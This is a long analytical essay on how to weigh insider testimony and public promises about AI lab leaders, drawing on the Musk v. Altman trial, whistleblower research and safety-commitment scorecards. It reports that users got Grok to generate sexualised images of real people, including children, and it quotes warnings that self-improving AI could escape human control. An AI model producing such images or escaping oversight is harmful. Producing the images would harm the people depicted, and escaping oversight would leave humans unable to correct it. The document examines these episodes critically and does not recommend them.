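Musk told the court that he had known about early discussions of a for-profit company but that Altman had reassured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Altman denied that he or the other founders had promised never to create a for-profit arm. When a lawyer asked whether xAI had trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's, Musk acknowledged that it "partly" had and called this a general practice among AI companies. His laboratory had therefore benefited from the work of the company he wanted to break up.

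Earlier in 2026 a different jury did rule on Musk's honesty, finding that he had defrauded Twitter's shareholders in 2022 by threatening to walk away from his purchase of the company. The News International reports that Musk argues on appeal that the shareholders never proved his announcement caused the fall in Twitter's share price on 13 May 2022. Even if that argument succeeded, it would not show that the announcement was truthful. Although the case had nothing to do with AI, it concerned public statements that affected investors, and Musk now makes such statements about a listed company that owns a frontier laboratory.

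### What OpenAI's former staff have said outside court

Jan Leike and Sutskever led OpenAI's superalignment team, whose task was to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time and that his team had struggled to get enough compute. *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his accusation that the company had let safety "take a back seat to shiny products". Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

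Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and promised to do it. Leike had complained about how OpenAI divided its resources, but he did not accuse anyone of lying.

Kokotajlo, who had left a month earlier, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He had hoped that the company would become more cautious as its models improved, and concluded that it would not. Nobody can yet check that prediction, but he also made a checkable claim to The New York Times, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied using the model in India, but acknowledged after the article appeared that it had. The episode reflects worse on Microsoft than on Altman, but it is a reason to take Kokotajlo's factual claims seriously.

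In April 2025 twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. They argued that OpenAI would betray its mission if the nonprofit gave up control, and that its leaders had used the nonprofit's authority to recruit and reassure staff. According to the brief, Altman told a staff meeting in late 2020 that the nonprofit's oversight was "paramount". Todor Markov made his accusation about the exit agreements in a declaration filed with the brief. The brief is useful because twelve people put their names to it and it describes what leaders told many employees at once, so others at the same meetings could contradict it.

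Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, compiled the "OpenAI Files", published in June 2025, from court documents, social media posts, open letters and news reports. Much of the material had already appeared elsewhere. The collection makes it easier to find but adds less new evidence than its size suggests, because a quotation that appears both there and in a newspaper is still one piece of evidence. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on the collection.

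Nolan's article repeats several of the harshest remarks, as reported by the journalist Karen Hao. Murati reportedly told staff in 2023 that she was not comfortable with Altman leading them to AGI. Sutskever reportedly said that Altman should not be the one with his "finger on the button". Hao also wrote that Dario and Daniela Amodei had described Altman's tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". These are accounts of private conversations, and the Amodeis lead OpenAI's closest competitor.

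Other former employees have been kinder. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year at OpenAI and helped build its coding tool, wrote in July 2025 that the company was chaotic and secretive. But he thought the people he met were trying to do the right thing, and that more people there worked on safety than outsiders assumed. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for AGI, left in October 2024, mainly to have more freedom to publish. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other laboratory was ready for AGI, and that he did not expect OpenAI's leaders to disagree.

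Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in The New York Times that people had told the chatbot very private things, and that relying on advertising would give the company a growing incentive to exploit them. OpenAI said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not sell users' conversations to advertisers. These assurances describe OpenAI's current rules, so they only partly answer her concern about where the incentives would lead.

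### Anthropic

Former employees of Anthropic have made few specific accusations against Dario Amodei in public. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 with an open letter warning that "the world is in peril" from several crises, including AI. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, at Anthropic and in society, but he described no incident and accused no one by name. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

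After he left in September, Coxon likewise warned about how powerful AI might become. Such statements show outsiders that informed people are worried, but they don't help much in judging whether Amodei is honest, because he says similar things himself.

Sutskever's deposition contains one of the few sworn accounts of Amodei by a former colleague. He recalled that Amodei, while at OpenAI, wanted to run all its research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these demands. Amodei's defenders can say he wanted authority to make the work safer, but Musk gave much the same reason for wanting control. The account is evidence of ambition, though it comes from someone on the other side of the dispute, and it doesn't suggest that Amodei deceived anyone.

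The thin record has several possible explanations besides good behaviour. Anthropic was small until recently and its founders have all stayed, so few people could have left after working closely with its leaders. Many former employees probably still own shares, and some may still be bound by mutual non-disparagement agreements. OpenAI is also older, and much of what the public knows about Altman came out only because his board dismissed him and Musk sued. Anthropic has not gone through a similar trial, so it is unclear whether its internal messages would show its leaders to be unusually candid.

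### Google DeepMind

The most serious complaints from DeepMind's staff about one of its founders concerned Mustafa Suleyman. DeepMind placed him on leave in 2019, and The Wall Street Journal later reported that the company had hired lawyers to investigate complaints that he bullied employees. Suleyman accepted that he had driven people too hard and apologised to those affected. Google nevertheless gave him a senior policy job, and he now leads AI development at Microsoft. His admission makes the complaints more certain than most criticism of laboratory leaders.

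In 2022 a former employee wrote in an open letter that DeepMind had taken far too long to deal with her complaint of sexual harassment by a senior colleague. The company said it had investigated thoroughly. Its leaders were responsible for the procedure rather than for the harassment itself.

Staff have also objected to military work. TIME reported that about 200 employees signed a letter in May 2024 asking Google DeepMind to end its contracts with armed forces. Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, assured staff that the laboratory would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that five people had resigned over Google's military ties and its decision to drop a public pledge against such uses, and that about 300 staff in London were trying to join a union. They were complaining about Google as much as about Hassabis, who did not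 have the final say over its contracts but had publicly defended dropping the pledge.

Nando de Freitas, a former research director at DeepMind, wrote in 2025 that employees regularly contacted him in despair about how to escape their notice periods and non-compete clauses. He was working for Microsoft, which wanted to hire such people. Some staff remain on the payroll for months after they stop work, which may be one reason why fewer people in London criticise their former employer while their knowledge is fresh.

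Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and said Google had acted very responsibly. His praise is useful because he had just given up his job and was criticising the industry as a whole. But he had worked in Google's other AI group, which merged with DeepMind only weeks before he left, so his praise is not evidence about how Hassabis ran DeepMind. Little public testimony from any source deals with Hassabis's honesty in private.

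### xAI

Several of Musk's co-founders thanked him warmly when they left. Igor Babuschkin, who left in August 2025 to start an investment firm, wrote that Musk had taught him to dig into technical problems personally and to work with extreme urgency. Jimmy Ba, who left in February 2026, thanked Musk for bringing the team together. Farewell posts are weak evidence, since few people criticize a powerful former boss while they still own shares in his company. Babuschkin's specific lesson is stronger evidence than general thanks, and it matches how Musk's critics describe him.

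Benjamin De Kraker left xAI on worse terms. In February 2025 he posted a ranking of AI models for coding, which placed xAI's unreleased Grok 3 below some OpenAI models. He said xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, and he resigned. Many employers would object to staff discussing an unreleased product, but Musk has often presented himself as a defender of free speech, and De Kraker had labelled the ranking as his opinion.

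More serious criticism came in February 2026, when a former employee told The Verge that "safety is a dead org at xAI". Another said that Musk was trying to make the model more unhinged because he associated safety with censorship. Musk replied on X that safety was everyone's job at the company, not that of a powerless department. The former employees were anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how close they were to Musk. But a month earlier, users had got Grok to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including children, and regulators in several countries had opened investigations. That independent evidence makes the claim of weak safeguards easier to believe, whatever Musk's motive was.

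### Meta

LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025, is the company's most prominent critic among its former AI staff. Besides doubting Wang's experience, he told the Financial Times that the published results for Llama 4, a model released in April 2025, "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different versions of the model for different tests, which made the results look better than any single version could have achieved. Meta had earlier denied a different accusation, that it trained the model on the test questions. The operators of one public ranking had also complained that Meta entered a specially adapted version, which gives LeCun's account some support.

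LeCun's account reflects worse on the team than on Zuckerberg. LeCun said Zuckerberg was very upset, lost confidence in everyone involved and then brought in new leaders. If so, Zuckerberg's staff had misled him as well as the public. But Zuckerberg was responsible for the company that released the results, and LeCun was explaining the reasons for a reorganisation he disliked.

Tijmen Blankevoort, a researcher who had worked on Llama, criticised the working culture at Meta in an essay he circulated inside the company when he left in the summer of 2025. He wrote that frequent performance reviews and job cuts had spread fear, and compared the problem to "metastatic cancer". He thought most of his colleagues did not know what their mission was. He later said that Meta's leaders had contacted him and responded well. The essay is fairly good evidence about morale because he wrote it for colleagues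 who could check it against their own experience, although Zuckerberg replaced much of the group's management around the same time.

The sworn evidence about Zuckerberg comes from people outside his AI laboratory. In April 2025 Wynn-Williams told a Senate subcommittee that Meta had worked with the Chinese authorities on censorship tools and had misled Congress about its plans in China. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality". Her evidence is relevant to Zuckerberg's candour with lawmakers but not to how he manages AI research.

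Former staff of the Chinese laboratories have said the least in public. In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' travel and that its parent company was holding their passports. People in that position would have good reason to be careful about criticising Liang even after they left, so the lack of public complaints about him is no evidence that he treats staff better than Altman or Musk does.

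## How much weight such testimony can bear

Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) quotes Judge Gonzalez Rogers as saying during the trial that the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". The jurors decided it on the deadline for suing, so they never had to say whom they believed. Anyone who wants to know whether Altman misled his colleagues has to weigh the witnesses without a jury's finding on their credibility, and no court has examined most of the other leaders.

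### The tests that courts give jurors

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court region that includes California, has model instructions for judges to read to jurors in civil trials. The Ninth Circuit's *1.14 Credibility of Witnesses* lists what a juror may consider:

- whether the witness could see, hear or know the things they describe;
- their memory;
- their manner while testifying;
- any interest they have in the outcome;
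- any bias or prejudice;
- whether other evidence contradicts them;
- whether their account is reasonable in light of all the evidence;
- anything else that affects how believable they are.

Jurors may accept part of a witness's testimony and reject the rest. They should not assume that someone is lying just because two accounts differ, since honest people forget things and remember the same event differently. The number of witnesses on each side does not necessarily decide the matter.

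The table applies the most useful tests to two of Altman's critics and two of his defenders.

| Test | Ilya Sutskever (critic) | Mira Murati (critic) | Greg Brockman (defender) | Bret Taylor (defender) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity to know | Worked with Altman from 2015, but got much of his evidence from Murati | Heard the disputed statements herself | Worked with Altman from 2015 | Has supervised Altman only since late 2023 |
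| Help for memory | His 2023 memo | Her 2022 memo and saved messages | His 2017 journal | Altman's written list of conflicts |
| Interest | Large OpenAI shareholder; runs a rival | Runs a rival | Larger OpenAI shareholder; defendant | Chairs the board that keeps Altman in his job |
| Contradiction | Signed the letter for Altman's return | Also backed Altman's return | Doubted Altman's judgement in 2017 | The directors he replaced disagree with him |

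Murati was best placed to know what happened, because she worked directly under Altman and her complaints concern what he said to her. Taylor was worst placed, because he arrived after the events she describes. Brockman mostly defended decisions that he and Altman had made together, so he was also defending himself. According to The Mendocino Voice, he and Sutskever wrote to Altman in 2017 that they did not "trust his judgments" during the negotiations with Musk.

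A witness's manner is a poor guide to their honesty, even for people in the courtroom. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled about 200 experiments in 2006 and found that people could tell lies from truth only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Murati's messages from the time are much better evidence than her long pause before she answered "Not always".

### Shareholders and rivals

Sutskever testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion in November 2025, according to the radio station 97.9 WEVE. He would lose about $700 million if a scandal cut OpenAI's valuation by a tenth. His accusation that OpenAI's chief executive lied is more credible because it went against his own financial interest.

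The same stake makes another part of his testimony less credible. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Sutskever also denied there had ever been a promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. That denial helped OpenAI, whose shareholders could have lost a great deal if Musk had won. Sutskever may well have been telling the truth, but his answer also served his financial interest. A reader's comment published with the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* adds that he assumed OpenAI was paying his lawyers.

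Sutskever also runs Safe Superintelligence, which could gain researchers and investors if Altman were disgraced, as could Murati's company, Thinking Machines. But Murati wrote her memo to Altman in 2022 and Sutskever wrote his to the directors in 2023, before either had founded a rival company, so competition between companies cannot explain the memos. Ambition inside OpenAI might explain some of what they wrote. Murati became interim chief executive when the board dismissed Altman, although she soon pressed for his return.

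Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, and Musk's lawyer asked why he had not given most of it to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). *OpenAI’s president does “all the things,” except answer a question*, a summary of press coverage, reports that he also owned 1% of the family office that manages Altman's wealth. Nearly everything he said in OpenAI's defence also protected his own fortune, so his admissions deserve more weight. The Sun Daily's *OpenAI co-founder testifies in Musk trial over $30 bn stake* (2026) reports that he had invested nothing in OpenAI, and that he conceded he never made a $100,000 donation he had pledged in 2015.

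Employees who own shares have a similar reason to speak well of their leader, so their praise is weaker evidence than their criticism. Rivals have the opposite incentive, so their criticism is the weaker evidence. Musk and the Amodeis all gained from doubts about Altman. Their incentive was unusually strong in the spring of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company were all preparing to sell shares to the public, as CBS News (2026) noted during the trial. A rival can still be right, though, so an interest of this kind is a reason to look for other evidence.

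### Four witnesses or one source

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows why it matters where witnesses got their information. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose that before hearing any witnesses you put the odds that a leader habitually misleads colleagues at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Four former colleagues then accuse him of it. Honest leaders also make enemies, so each accusation is only three times as likely if he does mislead people as if he doesn't. Each independent accusation therefore multiplies the odds by three. But if all four people are repeating what one person told them, the four accusations together multiply the odds by three only once.

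| Independent sources behind the four accusations | Odds that he habitually misleads | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Four | About 20 to 1 | 95% |
| Three | About 7 to 1 | 87% |
| Two | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| One | 3 to 4 | 43% |

The same four accusations can therefore make the charge nearly certain or leave it less likely than not. Treating accusers as independent when they are not causes a larger error as the list grows. According to DW, Musk's lawyer cited seven former OpenAI officials who had called Altman untrustworthy when he cross-examined Altman. Seven independent accusations would raise the odds in the example to more than 500 to 1, but nobody should treat those seven people as independent.

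The evidence against Altman overlaps most in Sutskever's memo, which relied on Murati's screenshots. Altman had supposedly misreported the opinion of a lawyer, Jason Kwon, on the GPT-4 Turbo safety review. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He also admitted that he had once thought he knew Altman's position on the review but had known it only at second hand, so he and Murati count as one source on that incident.

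Another claim came through even more people. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He got this from Murati, who was relating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and he did not check it with Lightcap. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, wrote in 2024 that it had not dismissed Altman but had asked him to choose between his two jobs. Sutskever also repeated a claim from Murati about why Brockman had left an earlier employer. When a lawyer asked Sutskever why he had not checked it with Brockman, Sutskever replied, "It didn't occur to me."

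But not all of the critics' evidence came from Murati. Sutskever's message to Altman in 2017 predates her arrival at OpenAI. Toner and Zilis, who were on different sides of most other arguments, both described the board's surprise at the release of ChatGPT, which they could observe for themselves.

OpenAI's lawyer tried to show that Toner was biased. She pointed out that Toner had once been associated with Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work whose former head, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei. Toner had also published an article in October 2023 that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he supported asking her to leave the board. His disapproval makes it less likely that he and Toner coordinated their stories out of friendship.

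The OpenAI witnesses seem to amount to two or three partly independent sources. That is enough to take the accusation of dishonesty seriously, but it is much weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of names.

### What studies of whistleblowers have found

Insiders do expose a good deal of corporate wrongdoing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases that the companies had not revealed themselves, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13%, and the SEC exposed 7%.

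The study started with frauds and worked back to the people who revealed them, so it cannot show how often an employee's accusation is true. The frauds were also only alleged, because the companies settled before any court ruled. Dyck and his co-authors removed cases that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, but they could not rule out that some of the remaining cases involved no fraud.

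The study suggests that a financial motive can bring out true accusations as well as false ones, which helps answer the common objection that accusers are only after money. Under American law, people who reveal fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. These rewards are most often available in healthcare, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. If money had mainly attracted false claims, healthcare should also have had a higher proportion of weak lawsuits, but it had a lower one.

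According to NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), investigators at the median organisation found 44% of misconduct allegations at least partly correct. The figure was 50% when the reporter gave a name and 34% when the report was anonymous. NAVEX sells systems through which staff report misconduct to their employers, and its data cover 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organisations in 2025.

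Those figures leave out reports with too little information to judge. A quarter of organisations confirmed fewer than 28% of allegations, and another quarter confirmed more than 62%. Employers also decide what counts as confirmed, and across all the organisations they confirmed only 16% of complaints about retaliation. Most of these complaints may have been wrong, or employers may be reluctant to find that they punished someone for speaking up.

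The lower rate for anonymous reports is relevant to xAI, whose harshest critics on safety spoke anonymously. But a journalist usually knows who an anonymous source is and can ask for documents, while a company investigating an anonymous report may have no way to question the person who made it. Most reports in NAVEX's data are also about ordinary workplace conduct, and very few can concern the founder of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The data justify little more than beginning with an open mind about a named insider's accusation.

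The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than 2 million reports made to American companies between 2004 and 2017. Surprisingly, managers were 47.7% more likely to confirm second-hand reports than first-hand ones. Stubben and Welch suggest in *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) that people report their own petty grievances but rarely bother to report someone else's. People with first-hand knowledge of serious wrongdoing may also stay silent because they took part in it.

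Some of the difference may reflect what managers believe rather than what happened. *Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues, 2024) found in later experiments that managers suspect first-hand reporters of self-interest and assume that people pass on only legitimate concerns. After seeing how much he had taken on trust, Sutskever called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". He also called the process that led to Altman's dismissal rushed and the board inexperienced.

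### The people who stay silent

Public testimony leaves out most of the people who know a leader. Satisfied former employees seldom have a reason to write about him, and current employees risk their jobs if they criticise him. Others stay silent because of contracts, shares or friendships. The trial corrected this only partly. More than 20 witnesses testified, but the lawyers chose them. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman week 3 analysis* (2026) highlights how intensely each side worked to discredit the other's main figures.

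How much the silence matters depends on why people stay silent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 people have worked closely with a leader. Each has a 30% chance of accusing him publicly if he habitually misleads people, and a 10% chance if he doesn't. Four accuse him independently, and 16 say nothing. Each silence counts slightly in his favour, because silence is 70% likely if he misleads people and 90% likely if he doesn't. With the same starting odds as before, the four accusations alone would make it 95% likely that he habitually misleads people, and the 16 silences lower that to 27%.

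If all 16 would have stayed silent whatever they thought, their silence is not evidence, and the probability stays at 95%. If eight of them were free to speak, it falls to 73%. Finding out why people are silent can therefore matter as much as hearing another accuser, so the terms of exit agreements matter to outsiders too.

In a study by Dyck and colleagues, 82% of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result. Many said they would not do it again. These are the employees' own accounts, and some had sued over their dismissal. But the study includes only people who spoke up, so it may leave out those who expected to suffer most. These consequences suggest that many people with something to report say nothing, although we can't infer from them what any particular silent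 person thinks.

### Lies, character and strategy

To show that a leader lied, an accuser needs evidence of what the leader said, what was true and what the leader knew at the time. A judgement of character, such as "toxic culture of lying", contains none of this evidence. It summarises a witness's experience, and an outsider can test it only by asking for the incidents behind it.

The GPT-4 Turbo incident comes closest to meeting the standard, because Altman's claim was in writing and Kwon reportedly denied it. Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that Murati has since testified under oath that the claim was false. The evidence still doesn't show what Altman knew. A message Kwon sent him before he wrote to Murati could show whether Altman misunderstood the advice or made it up.

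Many other complaints about leaders, such as Murati's 2022 memo and LeCun's doubts about Wang, are not about honesty. Someone could believe everything Altman said and still share Kokotajlo's fear that OpenAI would not become cautious enough. These complaints may matter more to the public than a misleading message about a safety review, since an honest leader can still be reckless.

A dispute over strategy can also turn into one about honesty. Jan Leike complained that his safety team at OpenAI struggled to get compute. This was a disagreement about priorities if the company's leaders simply preferred to spend the compute on products, but they deceived him if they promised it to him while intending to use it elsewhere.

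## Leaders' promises and forecasts compared with what happened

Outsiders can check whether OpenAI kept its promise to Leike's team without judging Altman's character. They need a dated statement of the promise, criteria for whether it was kept, and a record of what the company did next. They should set the criteria before looking at the record, because otherwise the company's supporters and critics will each choose the reading that suits them.

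A company breaks a promise when it does not do what it said it would by the time it said. It openly revises a promise when it announces and explains the change before the promise falls due. Some promises are too vague to test because no record could show that the company broke them.

ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) includes both vague and testable promises. Anthropic pledges in its filings to pursue the long-term benefit of humanity, which could describe almost anything it does. Its pledge of at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund can be checked by anyone with access to the accounts. Its founders' commitment to give away 80% of their wealth specifies an amount but no deadline, so a founder who hasn't given that much can always say they still plan to.

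### OpenAI's compute pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured so far to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ten months later Fortune (2024), citing about six people familiar with the team responsible, reported that OpenAI had never kept this promise and that its leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips.

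OpenAI had not made clear how much compute it was promising the team. Quartz repeats one source's complaint that nobody had settled whether the team would get 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The sources said the team's budget never came close to 20%, which would break a promise of 20% each year but not necessarily one of 5%. Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 and moved its work into wider research, so the team could not receive the promised compute under any interpretation.

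OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz. That summer Altman wrote on X that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". He presented this as the previous year's promise, but it was a different commitment, because safety efforts across a company can include stopping its current chatbot from giving rude answers. He published no figures.

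Keeping the original pledge would have taken a shrinking share of OpenAI's computing capacity, which its finance chief later put at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and about 1.9 in 2025. If the 2023 figure is roughly what OpenAI meant by the compute it had secured, a fifth of it was only about 2% of the company's 2025 capacity. OpenAI seems to have broken its promise to the team and then replaced it with one that outsiders cannot check. The evidence for the breach comes mostly from anonymous sources, although it matches what Leike said under his own name. None of it shows that OpenAI's leaders were insincere in July 2023.

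### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, sorted models by how dangerous they might be and set safeguards for each level. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Oxford research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind.

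Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". TIME reported that the company would still delay development if its leaders judged both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

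In exchange, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for published risk reports, outside reviewers and a safety roadmap. These give outsiders more information but do not force the company to stop.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Their complaint is reasonable, because competition was the most predictable pressure on a promise to pause, and people had joined or praised Anthropic partly because of that promise. But Anthropic openly revised the policy and explained the change, and no public evidence shows that it had reached a point where the old policy required a pause. In earlier versions, Anthropic had also reserved the right to loosen the rules if a reckless competitor got ahead. The revision should still make people value Anthropic's other voluntary commitments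 less, since the company can revise those too. Anthropic lists three more versions of the policy between April and May 2026.

Nine months later Anthropic did slow down on its own. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and argued that six weeks is substantial because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. The company went further than Mowshowitz had expected in October, when he concluded from the prospectus that it would slow down only if the whole industry did.

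A reader of the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might just have reached a natural gap between training runs. That would be hard to detect from outside, but the company could largely answer the question by letting an independent evaluator see the original schedule and the date training starts.

Investors did not punish the decision either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though a share price can move for many reasons in one day. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop altogether if it concluded nobody could build AI safely. He did not specify what evidence would persuade him, so the promise is too vague to test.

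### Google, xAI and Meta

In July 2023 Google and six other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models, including safety test results. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, without such a report. It published a short model card on 16 April. Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. General availability came in June, so the card was early by that standard. But anyone with a Google account could use the model by the end of March, and a report meant to inform the public is most useful before people start using the model. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking a similar pledge it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. When it released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published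 both a model card and a separate report on severe risks, which suggests that the criticism had some effect.

xAI's case is simpler because it set a date. Like Google, it had promised in Seoul to publish a framework for handling severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. On 10 February it published a draft that covered only future models it had not begun to develop, and said a revised version would follow within three months. The revised framework appeared on 20 August, more than three months late. xAI did not publicly explain the delay. It broke the deadline, and eventually did what it had promised.

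Meta's statements about open models, which anyone can download and modify, gave a stronger impression than their wording supported. In July 2024 Zuckerberg published a letter arguing that open models were safer and better for the world, and that Meta was committed to them. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new laboratory, but did not let people download it.

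Meta said, accurately, that it had always kept some models private and would go on developing both open and private ones. Zuckerberg had also told an interviewer in April 2024 that Meta would not release a model openly if a change in its abilities made doing so irresponsible. He therefore broke no specific promise, but developers who built their businesses on Meta's models had reason to expect more openness than he had promised.

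### Studies that score the companies

Individual cases can be unrepresentative, and several groups have tried to score every company on the same criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety frameworks of 12 companies using 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible.

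Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so known methods could close much of the gap. Every company scored under 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and several measured their own risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

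The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, because nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues also scored documents, so a company could score well with a framework it ignores, or score badly because it behaves well but writes little down. Anthropic's 34% predates the February 2026 revision of its framework. The wording of these frameworks now has legal consequences, because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

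In a 2025 study, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight voluntary commitments to the White House, using what each company had disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. Some of them may have had good security that they did not describe, so the study partly measures openness. OpenAI's broken compute pledge did not affect its score because the pledge was not among the eight commitments.

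The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, including safety research and plans for controlling very capable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies grades in the D range. The grades depend heavily on the panel's judgement, and the institute campaigns for stricter regulation. Anthropic came first in two of these three rankings, but a C+ and a score of 34% hardly show that it is safe.

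### The statement calling Anthropic unsafe

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that AI able to improve itself could escape human control, yet "races to build it first", and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 names by 24 November.

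Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, sets out three charges from the Center's announcement.

- **Anthropic promotes the self-improving AI that it warns about.** The record supports this. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as making self-improvement the core of the business plan, and METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. But Anthropic has been open about it, so this is an objection to the company's strategy and not a broken promise.
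- **Anthropic weakened its safety policy.** This is true of the commitment to pause. The statement's claim that it did so "quietly" is wrong about February's change, which the company announced in a blog post.
- **Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills.** The evidence is mixed. In October someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating, and safety advocates argued that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports. Yet Anthropic had publicly endorsed SB 53 in 2025.

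Anthropic promised to revise its draft bill. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the draft put older proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it would accept.

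Most of the thousand signatories have never worked at Anthropic and know only what the press has reported, so their signatures are not independent observations of the company. Some compete with it, including Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, has advised xAI. Still, the coalition is broad enough that one group's ideology or commercial interest is unlikely to explain the whole list.

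In his essay of 30 November, Amodei defended building frontier models by arguing that a careful company can raise standards for the others. He also called for legal limits on AI self-improvement and proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Nolan notes that Anthropic will try this itself for only 14 days. Outsiders could check that specific promise if the company publishes the dates.

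### Leaders' forecasts

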